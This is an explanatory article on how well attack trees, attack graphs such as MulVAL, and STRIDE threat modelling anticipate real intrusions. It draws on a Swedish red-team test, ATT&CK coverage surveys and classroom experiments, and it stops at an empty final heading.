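# Do attack trees and attack graphs anticipate the paths real intruders use?

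## What attack trees and attack graphs claim, and how they can miss a path

Threat modelling means working out in advance what an organisation needs to protect, from whom, and how somebody could get at it. The written result is a threat model. Two common forms are the attack tree, a diagram that splits an intruder's goal into smaller and smaller steps, and the attack graph, a network of steps that a program usually computes from data about an organisation's machines. Attack trees grew out of the fault trees that safety engineers draw to trace how a machine could fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) dates the first security version to 1991 and counts more than 30 related methods since. NATO and OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, both recommend attack trees for assessing threats.

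Such a diagram is a kind of forecast. It lists routes an intruder might take, and defenders spend money on blocking them. An intruder may or may not later use one of those routes.

### Attack trees

The usual reference for the method is Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*. The attacker's goal stands at the root, and each node below it is a sub-goal. Under an OR node the attacker needs only one of the children; under an AND node the attacker needs all of them. Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, in *Attack trees*, give a small tree for obtaining a paper document, and a version for a computer file could look like this:

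- Copy the file (OR)
  - Get an employee to hand it over (OR)
    - Bribe the employee
    - Blackmail the employee
  - Log in to the file server as an employee (AND)
    - Steal the employee's password
    - Get hold of the phone that receives the login code

An attack path is a complete way to get from the attacker's starting point to the goal. The tree contains three: bribery, blackmail, and the password together with the phone, because a stolen password alone is not enough.

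Once the tree exists, the analyst assigns values to the lowest nodes and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. If the values are prices, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's example, a safe, the only feasible attacks are cutting it open and bribing the owner for the combination. He writes that with this knowledge, "you know exactly how to defend this system against attack."

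He also shows what happens when a defender makes one route more expensive. In the priced version of the tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. If the owner pays the person who knows the combination enough to push the bribe up to $80,000, the cost of getting into the safe rises only to $60,000, because a thief would use threats instead. The value at the root depends on the cheapest branch, so if the analyst has forgotten a $10,000 branch, the real cost is $10,000 both before and after the pay rise.

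Schneier calls his sample attack tree incomplete, advises passing a tree to other people over several months so that they can add to it, and concedes that an analyst may still forget an attack.

### Attack graphs and MulVAL

Attack graphs suit computer networks, where the combinations of machines and flaws quickly become too many to track on a whiteboard. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing reproduce a graph drawn by hand by a red team (people authorised to attack a system as a real adversary would) at Sandia National Laboratories, and say that such graphs typically cover a wall from floor to ceiling.

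*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program of the same name that finds attacks by applying logical rules to facts about a network, instead of relying on people at a whiteboard. Most of the facts come from scanners on each machine, which report the programs running there, the user account each runs under, and their published flaws. Others come from firewall settings. For instance, `hacl(internet, webServer, TCP, 80)` means that anyone on the internet can reach the web server on port 80. The rules, 24 in 2005, describe general methods of attack, so an administrator doesn't have to rewrite them each time someone reports a new flaw.

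One rule covers remote break-ins. Suppose a program on some machine accepts network connections, runs under a certain user account, and has a flaw that lets outsiders gain privileges. An attacker who can reach that program over the network can then run any code on that machine with that account's privileges. MulVAL adds this conclusion to the facts that other rules can use, and keeps applying rules until they produce no new facts.

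Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, work through an example network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. The attacker exploits a flaw in the web server and can run code there. Because the firewall lets the web server talk to the file server, a second rule gives the attacker access to the file server. The graph then branches, because the attacker can either exploit a flaw in a program on the file server or, if someone has set the file-sharing permissions carelessly, alter files through the normal sharing protocol. Either way, the attacker can plant a malicious program among the files the workstation uses and gain control of the workstation when a user runs it.

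The resulting graph has the same AND and OR structure as an attack tree. All the conditions of a rule must hold (AND), while several rules may lead to the same conclusion (OR). The leaves are the facts from the scanners and firewalls. The 2006 paper presents the graph as a special case of Schneier's tree that a computer fills in.

MulVAL's selling point was its speed. In an earlier tool by Sheyner and others, each node represented a possible state of the whole network. That tool took about 15 minutes to analyze 10 machines with five flaws each, and the resulting graph had 10 million connections. MulVAL uses a node for each single statement about the network, and it handled 1,000 fully connected machines on one ordinary desktop computer of the time. This made it realistic to look for, in the 2006 paper's words, "all possible multi-stage, multi-host attack paths".

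### All paths, relative to a description

One working path is enough to show that a thief can get the file, but to show that no thief can, the analyst must list every path and block each of them. If the analyst overlooks a step that the attacker also has to take (a missing child under an AND node), the system is safer than it looks. Overlooking an alternative (a missing child under an OR node) leaves the system less safe than it looks, and the omission can't be seen in the diagram. Shostack (2014) uses the safe example again in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his handbook on threat modelling. An analyst who never thinks of pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer, he argues, will probably own a safe that can't withstand it. He also points out that there is no way of knowing how many nodes a branch should have.

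In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) showed how a computer can check whether an attack tree is complete. They describe the system as a finite set of states (door locked, camera on, attacker outside) with the possible moves between them, and compare the tree with every path through those states that ends at the goal. They argue that a defender needs a property they call Over-Match, which holds when every path to the goal falls under some branch of the tree. They expect trees made by hand to rarely cover the paths exactly.

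Their example is a safe in a back room. An attacker can get there unseen through a window, if it is open, or by switching off a camera and going through two locked doors. A tree with those two branches covers every path to the goal in their description of the building. They then add a roof window to the description. In both branches, the roof window is shut, so an attacker who climbs in through it follows neither. The earlier result was correct for the building as first described, without a roof window.

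Pinchinat and colleagues formally define a missing attack as a path in the system description that begins and ends where the tree's attacks do but is not in the tree. In one of their examples, a defender worries only about an intruder disabling alarm 1 and overlooks that cutting the power would also silence it. A program could flag the omission only because somebody had included the power switch in the description. Konsta, Spiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs*, call manual construction tedious, error-prone and non-exhaustive, but every automatic technique in the 20 papers they review also starts from some information about the system.

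Sheyner and Wing promise graphs that are "exhaustive (no attack is missed)", but they define an attack graph relative to an attack model, so the promise covers only attacks the model can represent. The model contains the machines, the connections, the login permissions between machines, the intrusion detector, the intruder, and a fixed list of actions the intruder can take. That list has five actions in their worked example, so the graph will contain every harmful combination of those five but omit any attack that needs another action.

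MulVAL in its 2005 form had several such gaps, some of them acknowledged in the paper that described it. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter data, because its flaw database did not record which data an attacker could read or change. By the paper's count, 84% of recorded flaws fell into the categories that MulVAL did model. The scanner could detect only flaws for which somebody had published a test, although an administrator could add a hypothetical flaw by hand and see what followed from it. The rules also covered only attackers who start from a part of the network where the administrator has allowed for malicious users, so if the administrator leaves out the accounts department, MulVAL will find no path that begins there.

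In 2006, Ou and colleagues considered the restrictions mild because, in their experience, computer attacks almost always result from misconfigurations. That may well be right about attacks that a scanner can detect, but it doesn't cover an attack that relies on an employee accepting a bribe.

The tools can still be useful despite these gaps. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found a breach of the access policy that the administrators then fixed. Sommestad and Sandström used data from a commercial scanner to test how much MulVAL overlooks in practice, and other researchers have counted the branches that people leave out of hand-drawn attack trees.

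### What one omitted branch costs

A small calculation shows why a single gap can matter so much. Suppose a tree has four branches under an OR node, and each independently has a 5% chance of giving an intruder success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If the defenders cut each branch's chance to 0.5%, the risk calculated from the tree falls to 1 − 0.995⁴, or 2.0%.

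Now suppose there was a fifth branch, also at 5%, that nobody listed and nobody worked on.

| | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the four listed branches | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| True risk, with the unlisted fifth branch | 22.6% | 6.9% |

Before the fixes, the tree understated the risk by about a fifth. After the fixes, the true risk is about three and a half times the tree's figure. The defenders believe they have removed nearly 90% of the risk, but they have removed about 70%. The omission matters more as they get better at dealing with the listed branches, and if they closed all four completely, a 5% risk would remain.

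The figures are illustrative, and they treat the branches as independent for convenience. Kordy and colleagues point out that calculating probabilities on a tree takes extra assumptions of this sort, which cost estimates do not need. Real branches are seldom independent, because an intruder skilled enough for one is often skilled enough for another. Dependence changes the overall risk but cannot bring it below the risk of the unlisted fifth branch. Blocking the other four may even raise that branch's risk, since it gives an intruder more reason to look for another way in, as Schneier's thief did when the price of a bribe went up.

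### Six kinds of miss

"The model missed it" can describe quite different failures, which call for different remedies. Imagining more attacks will not help an organisation that had already recorded the path and ignored it. The cases that follow use six kinds of failure, two of which depend on the terms defined here. The system boundary is the limit of what a threat model examines. A trusted component is a product, supplier, person or piece of hardware that the analyst assumes will not act against the owner. The examples are invented and all concern the theft of a file.

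| Kind of miss | What happened | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the boundary | The path ran through something the model did not examine | The tree covers the company's own servers; the thief copies the file from its accountants |
| Assumed away | The path ran through a trusted component | The analyst trusts the maker of the backup software; its next update contains a back door |
| Step missing from a listed branch | The model had the general route but lacked a step the intruder used | The tree has "log in as an employee" but not the helpdesk, which resets the login code for a caller |
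| Listed but not acted on | The model had the path and the organisation left it open | The tree names an unpatched server; eight months later the thief uses it |
| No model drawn | The organisation had no threat model for the system | A small firm never considered the question, and the thief guesses a password |
| Not known from the public record | Outsiders cannot tell what the model contained, or whether one existed | The company announces the theft and publishes nothing about its planning |

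It can be hard to distinguish what is "outside the boundary" from what is "assumed away". The accountants in the table never appear in the tree, while the backup software appears as part of the system but with no attack beneath it. Schneier thought trees could expose such assumptions, for example that the security of an encryption program depends on nobody bribing its programmers. Once an assumption is written down, a colleague can challenge it. Boundaries are often sensible, but an attack can still fall outside all of them. Shostack mentions an attack in which a thief chills a computer's memory chips and pulls them out to read them. A word processor's developer will leave that to the operating system, and the operating system's developer may leave it to the hardware. An intrusion with several steps can also involve more than one kind of miss.

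### Why nobody can state a general miss rate

Researchers who compare a model with real attacks use two measures. Recall is the share of the real attacks that the model contained, and precision is the share of the attacks in the model that proved real. In the calculation above, the tree had four of five branches, so its recall was 80%.

Outside controlled tests, nobody can calculate recall for threat models in general. No public dataset pairs models drawn beforehand with later breaches. Organisations keep their threat models confidential because a list of ways in would help an attacker. Many victims had no model, and it is unclear whether they should be counted. Undetected intrusions can't be counted, and they probably include a larger than usual share of paths that nobody was watching, so leaving them out would make models look better than they are. Famous breaches may make models look worse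 than they are, since breaches become famous partly because they surprise people.

Once investigators have published an intruder's route, it looks obvious in hindsight, and a sufficiently general diagram will seem to have included it all along. Shostack's suggested top-level headings for a tree, for example, include physical access, subverting software and subverting a person. Almost every intrusion involves at least one of these, so a tree that stopped there would have nearly perfect recall but would give a defender almost no guidance on what to do.

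For these reasons, a path counts as anticipated in every case below only if a document dated before the intrusion names it. A heading as broad as "subvert software" does not count, and neither does an official's later recollection that everyone knew. This rule will sometimes be unfair to a defender, because an engineer may have described the exact route in a meeting that nobody minuted. Where an organisation has published nothing either way, the case is recorded as not known from the public record, not as a miss.

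## An attack graph tested against two red teams in Sweden

Researchers can calculate recall if they control the network, keep the model's predictions and record what the attackers do. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) did this for MulVAL, the program that computes attack graphs from scans and firewall settings, in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. To their knowledge, it was the first test of an attack-graph tool against observed attacks. The closest earlier study they found ran MulVAL on seven servers at different times and checked that its results changed when the servers did, but did not compare the results with real attacks.

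They thought such tools would most likely give correct answers if they received correct data, but doubted that an ordinary organisation could supply it.

### The networks and the attackers

The test ran on more than a thousand virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The researchers monitored 199 of them as targets, in eight fictitious organisations. Some organisations had only a few computers, while others had several network zones with firewalls between them. The machines ran various versions of Windows and Linux with ordinary office and server programs.

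Scripts simulated the staff. The researchers based them on the records of 17 real computer users, so the scripts sent emails, browsed and opened files at the pace of a normal working week. They also clicked every link and opened every attachment they received. To account for this in the model, the researchers switched on MulVAL's setting for gullible users on these machines.

The researchers gave MulVAL validated configuration files and firewall settings to describe the network's layout. To identify vulnerabilities, they ran Nexpose, a commercial scanner, repeatedly under controlled conditions and gave MulVAL the results. Few companies could describe their own network as accurately. The researchers then used MulVAL to look for every way an attacker on the internet could run code on each machine. Searching up to 60 steps deep, they found 495,360 attack paths, which were not ranked by importance.

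Two teams attacked the networks independently from noon on a Tuesday in November 2012 until noon that Thursday. One consisted of security researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, the other of specialists from the Swedish Armed Forces. They had to find secret keys in the eight networks, and they used only publicly available tools and known exploits (programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw). They logged 134 attempts to break in and 31 network scans. They gained control of 40 machines, each time with full administrator (root) privileges. Screen recordings from some of the attackers' computers agreed closely with the logs.

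### Six of 40 break-ins predicted

The comparison concerns full control of a machine, since that is what the attackers obtained in every successful case.

| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Full control impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |
| Total | 40 | 159 | 199 |

The teams took over 40 machines, of which MulVAL had marked 6 as possible, a recall of 15%. It had marked 80 machines as possible in total, so its precision was 7.5%. The teams also took over 34 of the 119 machines it had marked impossible, or 29%, so these were almost four times as likely to be taken over as those marked possible.

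Against these two teams, MulVAL's list was a worse guide to which machines to protect first than a random choice would have been. The teams took over about a fifth of all the machines, so 80 picked at random would have included about 16 of those they took over, while MulVAL's 80 included six.

The 40 break-ins were not independent trials, however. The teams took over 24 of the machines through the same Windows flaw, which had a catalogue number from 2008 and which the scanner had failed to report. That one omission strongly affects the figures in the table, and the fourfold difference could easily have come out otherwise on another network. The low recall depends on it less, because MulVAL still missed ten of the other 16 machines.

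MulVAL's prediction counted as a success only if it included both the right machine and the flaw that the attackers used. In three of the 34 misses, MulVAL had reported the machine as reachable, but no path in its graph included that flaw.

### Why MulVAL missed the other 34

The first error came from the scanner. On all 34 machines, the attackers used a vulnerability that Nexpose had not reported. They used seven such vulnerabilities, with catalogue numbers from 1999 to 2010, so none was new in November 2012. Sommestad and Sandström had reason to expect gaps, because an earlier evaluation had found that scanners detect only about half of the vulnerabilities in a network.

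With the missing vulnerabilities added to its data by hand, MulVAL found that an attacker could fully control only seven of the 34 machines it had missed, which brought the total to 13 out of 40. It still marked the other 27 as impossible to control fully, although it now showed that an attacker could run code on them with lower privileges.

Those 27 machines exposed an error in MulVAL itself. It distinguishes between root privileges, a particular user's privileges, and a vague category called `someUser`. It assigned `someUser` to every remote exploit, meaning one used from another machine, and reserved root for local exploits, which work only for somebody who can already run code on the machine. An intruder who broke in over the network therefore always needed something more to gain full control in MulVAL's graph, such as a local flaw or a root account captured elsewhere. If the machine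 offered neither, the graph showed full control as impossible.

The attackers needed no such extra step, because all seven vulnerabilities can give an intruder full control immediately. The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, marked six of the seven as having full impact on the machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability, which was a strong hint of this.

In all 13 successes, the graph had the attacker first gain limited access and then raise it to root, or reuse a root account from another part of the network, but the real attackers did neither. If a prediction must match the whole attack path and not just the machine, MulVAL's recall stays at zero even after the missing vulnerabilities are added to its data.

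When the researchers also overrode the privilege setting, so that these vulnerabilities gave root access, MulVAL predicted all 40 break-ins. (The paper's conclusion says all but one, without explaining the difference.) MulVAL's logic could therefore represent what the attackers did. But the researchers knew which vulnerabilities to add because they had seen the attackers use them, and an administrator wouldn't have that list before an attack. Anybody could have corrected the faulty privilege rule in advance, however.

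Even without changing the privilege rule, MulVAL could predict all 40 of the machines that were taken over. This required adding the missing vulnerabilities and counting a machine as predicted if MulVAL found that an attacker could run code there with any privileges. But by that standard, MulVAL also flagged the vast majority of the machines that nobody had taken over. Flagging all 199 machines would have given 100% recall and 20% precision, but would not have helped the administrator decide where to start.

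The attacks stayed inside the system boundary and used ordinary software that the model covered. The scanner's failure counts, as in the other cases, as a step missing from a listed branch, because MulVAL had a rule for breaking in through a network flaw but no record that this machine had one. The wrong privilege level fits that category less well, because the model included the step and had only its consequence wrong.

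### Objections to the test

Sommestad and Sandström concede that the networks were unusually weak. Some machines had not been updated for a decade, and the networks lacked the custom-built applications and large business systems that real organisations use. They reply that old, well-known flaws should have made the predictions easier, because such flaws are well documented publicly. This is a convincing defence of the recall figure, which custom-built software would probably have lowered further, since a scanner looks for published flaws. The defence does not extend to the compromise rates, because nobody should expect two competent teams to take over 29% of the "impossible" machines in a well-maintained company within two days.

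The researchers say this was to some extent a test of the scanner, but a perfect scan would still have left 27 of the 40 break-ins unpredicted. They consider it fair to test the scanner and attack graph together, because supporters of attack graphs have repeatedly said that automatic input from scanners is what makes the method practical. MulVAL's developers favour Nessus, a different scanner, but the earlier evaluation gave no reason to expect significantly better results from it.

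A harder problem is that a failed attack does not prove an attack impossible. The researchers accept this for the 74 machines that MulVAL marked as possible to take over but the teams did not take over. The attackers tried and failed on some of these machines, and scanned others without finding anything worth trying. They mostly tried password guessing, malicious email attachments and flaws in web applications, and rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's paths. With another week, they might have taken over many more of the 74, so the precision of 7.5% partly reflects how the teams spent their 48 hours.

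Later work at the same institute shows how much an attack's spread depends on the attacker. *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (Holm and Helgeson, 2026) reports 283 six-hour runs in which four automated attack programs, each starting with access to one machine, tried to spread through copies of the same 56-machine network. Lore took over 97% of the machines on average and Caldera 7%, while Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit took over none. Lore is the institute's own product, so its lead over the others should be read with some caution. But a defender who had watched only Caldera would have wrongly concluded that most of the network was secure.

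This uncertainty does not affect the 34 break-ins on "impossible" machines. Some defenders of attack graphs might say that "possible" only ever meant "not ruled out", however unlikely the attack. On that reading, the failed attacks do not show that the graph was wrong, but each of the 34 break-ins is still an error. Sommestad and Sandström also point out that a tool built to rule nothing out should have assumed the worst about remote exploits, namely that they may give root access, whereas MulVAL made a milder assumption.

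They also discuss whether the attackers were representative. The teams included no criminals running networks of hijacked computers and no disgruntled employees. They argue that a scanner-based model ought to be best at predicting attackers who use only public exploits, since the scanner is supposed to list the flaws those exploits need. The test was therefore favourable to MulVAL in this important respect. MulVAL would presumably have done even worse at predicting the attacks of a spy service with unpublished exploits, or a thief with an accomplice on the staff.

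The researchers expected similar results from other attack-graph tools of the time, such as TVA and NetSPA, because those tools work in much the same way. They cautioned against relying too much on a single exercise and called for further tests. In the meantime, they recommended expecting less of attack graphs as a practical tool.

### Which attacks the rules can describe

MulVAL already had rules for the type of break-in seen in the Swedish exercise, but intruders elsewhere also do things that no rule describes. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*. They found 938 publications that mention MulVAL, checked them for new rules, and identified 38 that extended the program. They then compared all the published rules with ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed intruder behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE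 maintains.

ATT&CK sorts this behaviour by tactic, the intruder's immediate aim (such as getting in, stealing passwords or avoiding detection), and by technique, the means of achieving it. It also lists which known groups of attackers have used each technique. Tayouri and colleagues counted a technique as covered if the published rules could express at least one way of carrying it out.

By this standard, the rules covered 42 of 205 techniques, or 20%. Both numbers count a technique again for each tactic it serves. Without the repetitions, the rules covered 34 of 177, which is 19%. Coverage varied a great deal between tactics:

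| Tactic | Techniques in ATT&CK | Covered by MulVAL rules |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 9 | 5 |
| Credential access | 14 | 7 |
| Execution | 10 | 5 |
| Persistence | 18 | 2 |
| Defence evasion | 37 | 3 |
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 0 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0 |

The rules tend to cover popular techniques. ATT&CK listed 2,390 pairings of an attacker group with a technique it had used, and the rules covered the technique in 811 of them, or 34%. The covered techniques included phishing and persuading a user to open a malicious file. Each pairing counts once, however often the group used the technique, so the 34% is not a share of attacks.

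The two percentages also don't measure recall for attack paths. Some of the gaps matter little, because leaving out a step that the intruder needs anyway makes the model overestimate what he can do. MulVAL has no rules for reconnaissance, so in effect its attacker already knows the network. It also has none for command and control, the ways an intruder communicates with machines he already controls, so in effect its attacker can always reach those machines.

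The gaps among the techniques for getting in are more dangerous, because an intruder can use one in place of another. The five covered techniques are phishing, malicious websites, flaws in applications open to the internet, the use of valid accounts, and remote-access services. The rules omit supply-chain compromise, in which the intruder arrives through a supplier's product, service or access. They also omit the technique that ATT&CK calls "trusted relationship", in which the intruder uses access that an organisation has granted to a partner. Even with every published rule and perfect data, the graph would therefore show no intruder entering through a supplier.

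The count of 42 techniques also overstates what MulVAL covers in practice, because an organisation that downloaded it would not have had all of them. The rules came from many separate papers, and Tayouri and colleagues left the work of merging them for later. Some rules duplicated others, and a basic term such as "user" could mean an account in one paper and a person in another. Tayouri and colleagues do not expect any tool to cover all of ATT&CK, but they still concluded that MulVAL "cannot be considered a reliable risk assessment tool yet".

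### Few tests since

Field tests that compare a computed attack graph with what human attackers then do are still rare. Researchers keep publishing new tools but mostly evaluate them in other ways.

One way to test an attack model is to reconstruct a famous incident. *SoK* (2023), a review of research that uses ATT&CK, reports that the developers of enterpriseLang, a language for modelling attacks on organisations, tested it by modelling the 2015 cyber attack in Ukraine and the 2016 theft from Cayman National Bank. The review also describes a program that generates attack sequences and reproduced the one used by Triton, malware discovered in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such exercises show that a model can express a known attack, but not that it would have picked out that attack beforehand from all the others it can express.

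Other tools draw the graph from an actual attack. *SAGE* (2021) describes a program that condensed 330,270 intrusion alerts from a 2018 penetration-testing contest into 93 attack graphs, which show how six teams pursued their objectives. The graphs can save an analyst from reading the alerts one by one, but the program can draw them only from attacks that have already happened. *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs* (2024) adapts the program to run during an attack and predict the intruder's next action, and reports that very few studies attempt such forecasts. The adapted program still depends on alerts, so it can't warn about an intruder the detection system hasn't noticed.

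*AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Singapore Armed Forces that addresses the kinds of error found in the Swedish test. MulVAL and similar tools rely on vulnerability databases without checking that an exploit works. The Singapore system has language models try each exploit on the target machine before it can enter the graph. It first lists the software on every machine, then searches the internet for known vulnerabilities and exploit code. It also proposes attacks on careless configuration and, for machines with human users, deception such as phishing.

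To test an exploit, the system launches it from a computer in the same part of the network, so that a firewall can't block it. The language model must then create a file in a particular place on the target. If the exploit is supposed to raise the attacker's privileges, the file has to go into a directory reserved for the administrator, and the system checks through a separate channel that it is there. This shows whether the exploit leads to full control. Only exploits that pass go into the graph, with a record of the access each one requires and gives.

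However, Tung and colleagues built the system to write scenarios for defence exercises. In a questionnaire at a 2025 exercise with 46 machines, participants rated the computer-generated attack paths about as engaging, believable, challenging and instructive as those written by experts. Nobody compared the graph with the choices of independent attackers. The method also requires full access to every machine and permission to attack it, which is easier to get on a training network than in a working hospital or bank.

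*The MAL Simulator* (2026) presents a program that simulates attacks and defences on a graph, and explains why a proper test is difficult. The developers say they did not evaluate how well it predicts. To do so, they would have to compare the simulation with a reference environment called ADS-24, with the same attacker operating in both. ADS-24 has an automated attacker, but reproducing its decision-making in the simulator is a substantial task. The developers did check one assumption, that false alarms are spread evenly over the machines and the types of attack, and found that it was wrong.

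## Experiments that count what analysts leave out

Researchers can rarely compare hand-drawn threat models with an attacker's route, as Sommestad and Sandström did with MulVAL's graphs. Instead, they usually give several teams the same system to analyse and check each team's threats against a reference list. Most of these experiments use STRIDE, a method Microsoft developed for finding weaknesses in software designs.

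STRIDE stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as another user or program), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The analyst first draws a diagram of the system's users, programs and data stores, and the data passing between them. A table then shows which kinds of threat to consider for each part, such as spoofing and repudiation for an outside user, or all six for a program. Microsoft's reference book on the method has 12 trees of ready-made threats, and the analyst goes through the relevant trees to decide which threats apply.

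### Ten student teams with the catalogue open

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, studied 57 master's students in computer science across three years of a course. In the first two years, 41 of them worked in ten teams on an online publishing system for newspapers that did not yet have passwords, logs or encryption. They had three 2.5-hour lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. The course projects made up about half of their grade.

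Two of the researchers marked the results. They identified which of the book's ready-made threats applied to the system, about 60 for each team, and counted how many the team had found. On average, a team listed 21.1 correct threats, missed 38.7 and added 4.9 wrong ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts for each team.

| Team | Correct | Overlooked | Wrong | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
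| 9 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 96% |
| 6 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 63% |
| 4 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 37% |
| 1 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 29% |
| 8 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 25% |
| 2 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 21% |
| 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 13% |

The average precision was 81%, so most of the threats the students listed were correct. The average recall was only 36%, and without team 9 it would have been 29%. That team had chosen the smallest part of the system to analyse, but across the ten teams the size of the diagram did not predict how many correct threats a team found.

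The students had to use the catalogue in front of them, so they didn't need to imagine the threats they overlooked. Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. The denial-of-service trees, with 20 ready-made threats, produced the most omissions, almost three for every correct answer. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed, although the teams that found the search harder tended to get better results.

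In the third year, 16 students in four teams added login and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their recall was 31%, down from 36%. This small drop means little, because their diagrams were more than three times as large and only one researcher marked their work. But the low recall was evidently not limited to the unprotected system.

### What a textbook yardstick can measure

These figures measure recall against the 12 trees in a textbook. If a team overlooked a route into the system that was missing from those trees, its recall did not fall. A team that thought of such a route would have lost precision, because the researchers accepted a threat as correct only if they could relate it to an entry in one of the trees. Recall against everything a real intruder might try was presumably even lower, since the students had no printed prompt for attacks outside the trees.

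The marking was also generous because a team that mentioned eavesdropping on one connection got credit for that kind of threat everywhere in the system. If the researchers had required a separate entry for each place, the average team would have had to list 214 threats.

A more serious objection is that the researchers gave every kind of threat the same weight. A team could miss 39 minor threats and still have a useful model if it found the serious ones. The course did not include risk assessment, so it is unclear from the results whether the teams found the serious threats.

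Another experiment, by Opdahl and Sindre, compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are short descriptions of how somebody could abuse a function of the system. Attack trees seemed to help the 63 students find more threats, according to a summary by Scandariato and colleagues, but the experiment did not check whether the threats were correct.

STRIDE has two variants, in which the analyst examines the diagram either one element at a time or one interaction at a time. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated a 2018 comparison of these variants, this time with 45 students. Both experiments found no significant difference in precision or in the number of correct threats per hour. The 2018 experiment did find a significant difference in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure.

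### Professionals at two vehicle companies

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tested professionals at two companies on their own companies' systems. Participants at a multinational maker of trucks and buses analysed a system that lets a driver update a truck's control software through a phone app. Most of them had security training or were security experts. Participants at a smaller firm that develops and tests self-driving technology were mostly security novices, and they analysed a platform for testing vehicle components.

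Each company formed two teams of three or four people. One team used ordinary STRIDE, and the other used a risk-first variant, in which analysts first decide which data and functions matter most and then look only for threats to those.

There was no reference list, so Tuma and colleagues could not calculate recall, but they did compare the two teams' findings at each company. At the truck company, one team listed 12 correct threats and the other 13, with six in common, making 19 different threats in total. At the self-driving company, the teams listed 40 and 32, with 14 in common, making 58 in total. None of the four teams found more than 69% of its company's combined list, and one found only 55%. Their actual recall was lower than this if both teams at their company missed any threats.

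Some of the gaps were deliberate. Six threats at the truck company appeared only on the ordinary STRIDE team's list. The risk-first team left out three because it treated similar parts of the diagram as one, and it considered the other three but judged them infeasible. None of the six was high priority.

The ordinary STRIDE teams had more serious gaps. At the truck company, the risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, and the ordinary team found only four of them. At the self-driving company, the two teams found 17 high-priority threats between them. The risk-first team found 15 and the ordinary team six, with four in common. This partly answers the objection about minor threats, because a team can miss serious ones too. Tuma and colleagues credit the risk-first method for the difference, but each company had only one team per method, so the people in the teams may also explain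 it.

The study gives little reason to think professionals leave out much less than students do. The security experts at the truck company listed far fewer threats than the novices at the other firm, partly because they discussed each attack's feasibility in more detail and discarded many. A larger share of the threats they kept were high-priority. Their errors were mostly in how they wrote up the threats. The researchers marked 15 of one expert team's threats wrong, and 13 of those lacked the detail needed to judge them.

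### Assumptions that remove threats

Analysts usually dismiss a threat because of an assumption about the system. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 such assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, a service that delivers invoices and payslips by email, online banking and post. Students drew 91 of the models and experts drew the other five, each working alone on paper for two and a half hours.

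The participants used assumptions mainly to exclude threats. This was the purpose of 58% of the students' assumptions and 74% of the experts', although five experts are too few to show that experts exclude more. One participant assumed that "Encryption keys are stored safely", which excludes every attack that begins with a stolen key. Another assumed that the company used a trustworthy email provider. About one in eight assumptions relied on trusting an outside party in this way.

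Van Landuyt and Joosen judged only 6.5% of the students' assumptions implausible, although about a quarter of the students made at least one of these. One student wrote that delivery status reports contained nothing useful to an attacker, but they reveal who has received and read a document. Even a plausible assumption can fail later, because a supplier may turn out to be less trustworthy than it seemed and attackers learn new techniques.

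When that happens, somebody has to reconsider the threats that the assumption removed. The students' models would have made this difficult, because 70% of their assumptions gave a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without saying which threats it was meant to rule out. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording both the condition and the threats, so that an organisation can look up what it excluded and why. They mention SecureDrop, a system whistleblowers use to send documents to the press, as a project that publishes its main security assumptions.

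In the truck system, an assumption can hide an attack. Tuma and colleagues explain that analysts may assume an authenticated, encrypted connection between the company's central systems and the phone app. They can then skip the threat of somebody impersonating the download program to distribute malicious updates. The connection would stop an impostor, but an intruder who had broken into the central systems could send malicious updates through the real download program. The analysts would have to notice this attack under another heading, such as tampering.

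The short time allowed may have encouraged participants in the assumptions study to exclude more threats than they otherwise would have. Van Landuyt and Joosen reply that companies are also short of time. The two researchers had also narrowed the task by leaving out denial of service and elevation of privilege, and by giving participants a diagram with a boundary that let them concentrate on threats from outside. Much of what an insider could do was therefore out of scope before the participants wrote down any assumptions. In this report's terms, paths excluded by the boundary are "outside the boundary", and paths the participants excluded themselves are "assumed away".

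### Readers who do not miss the missing branches

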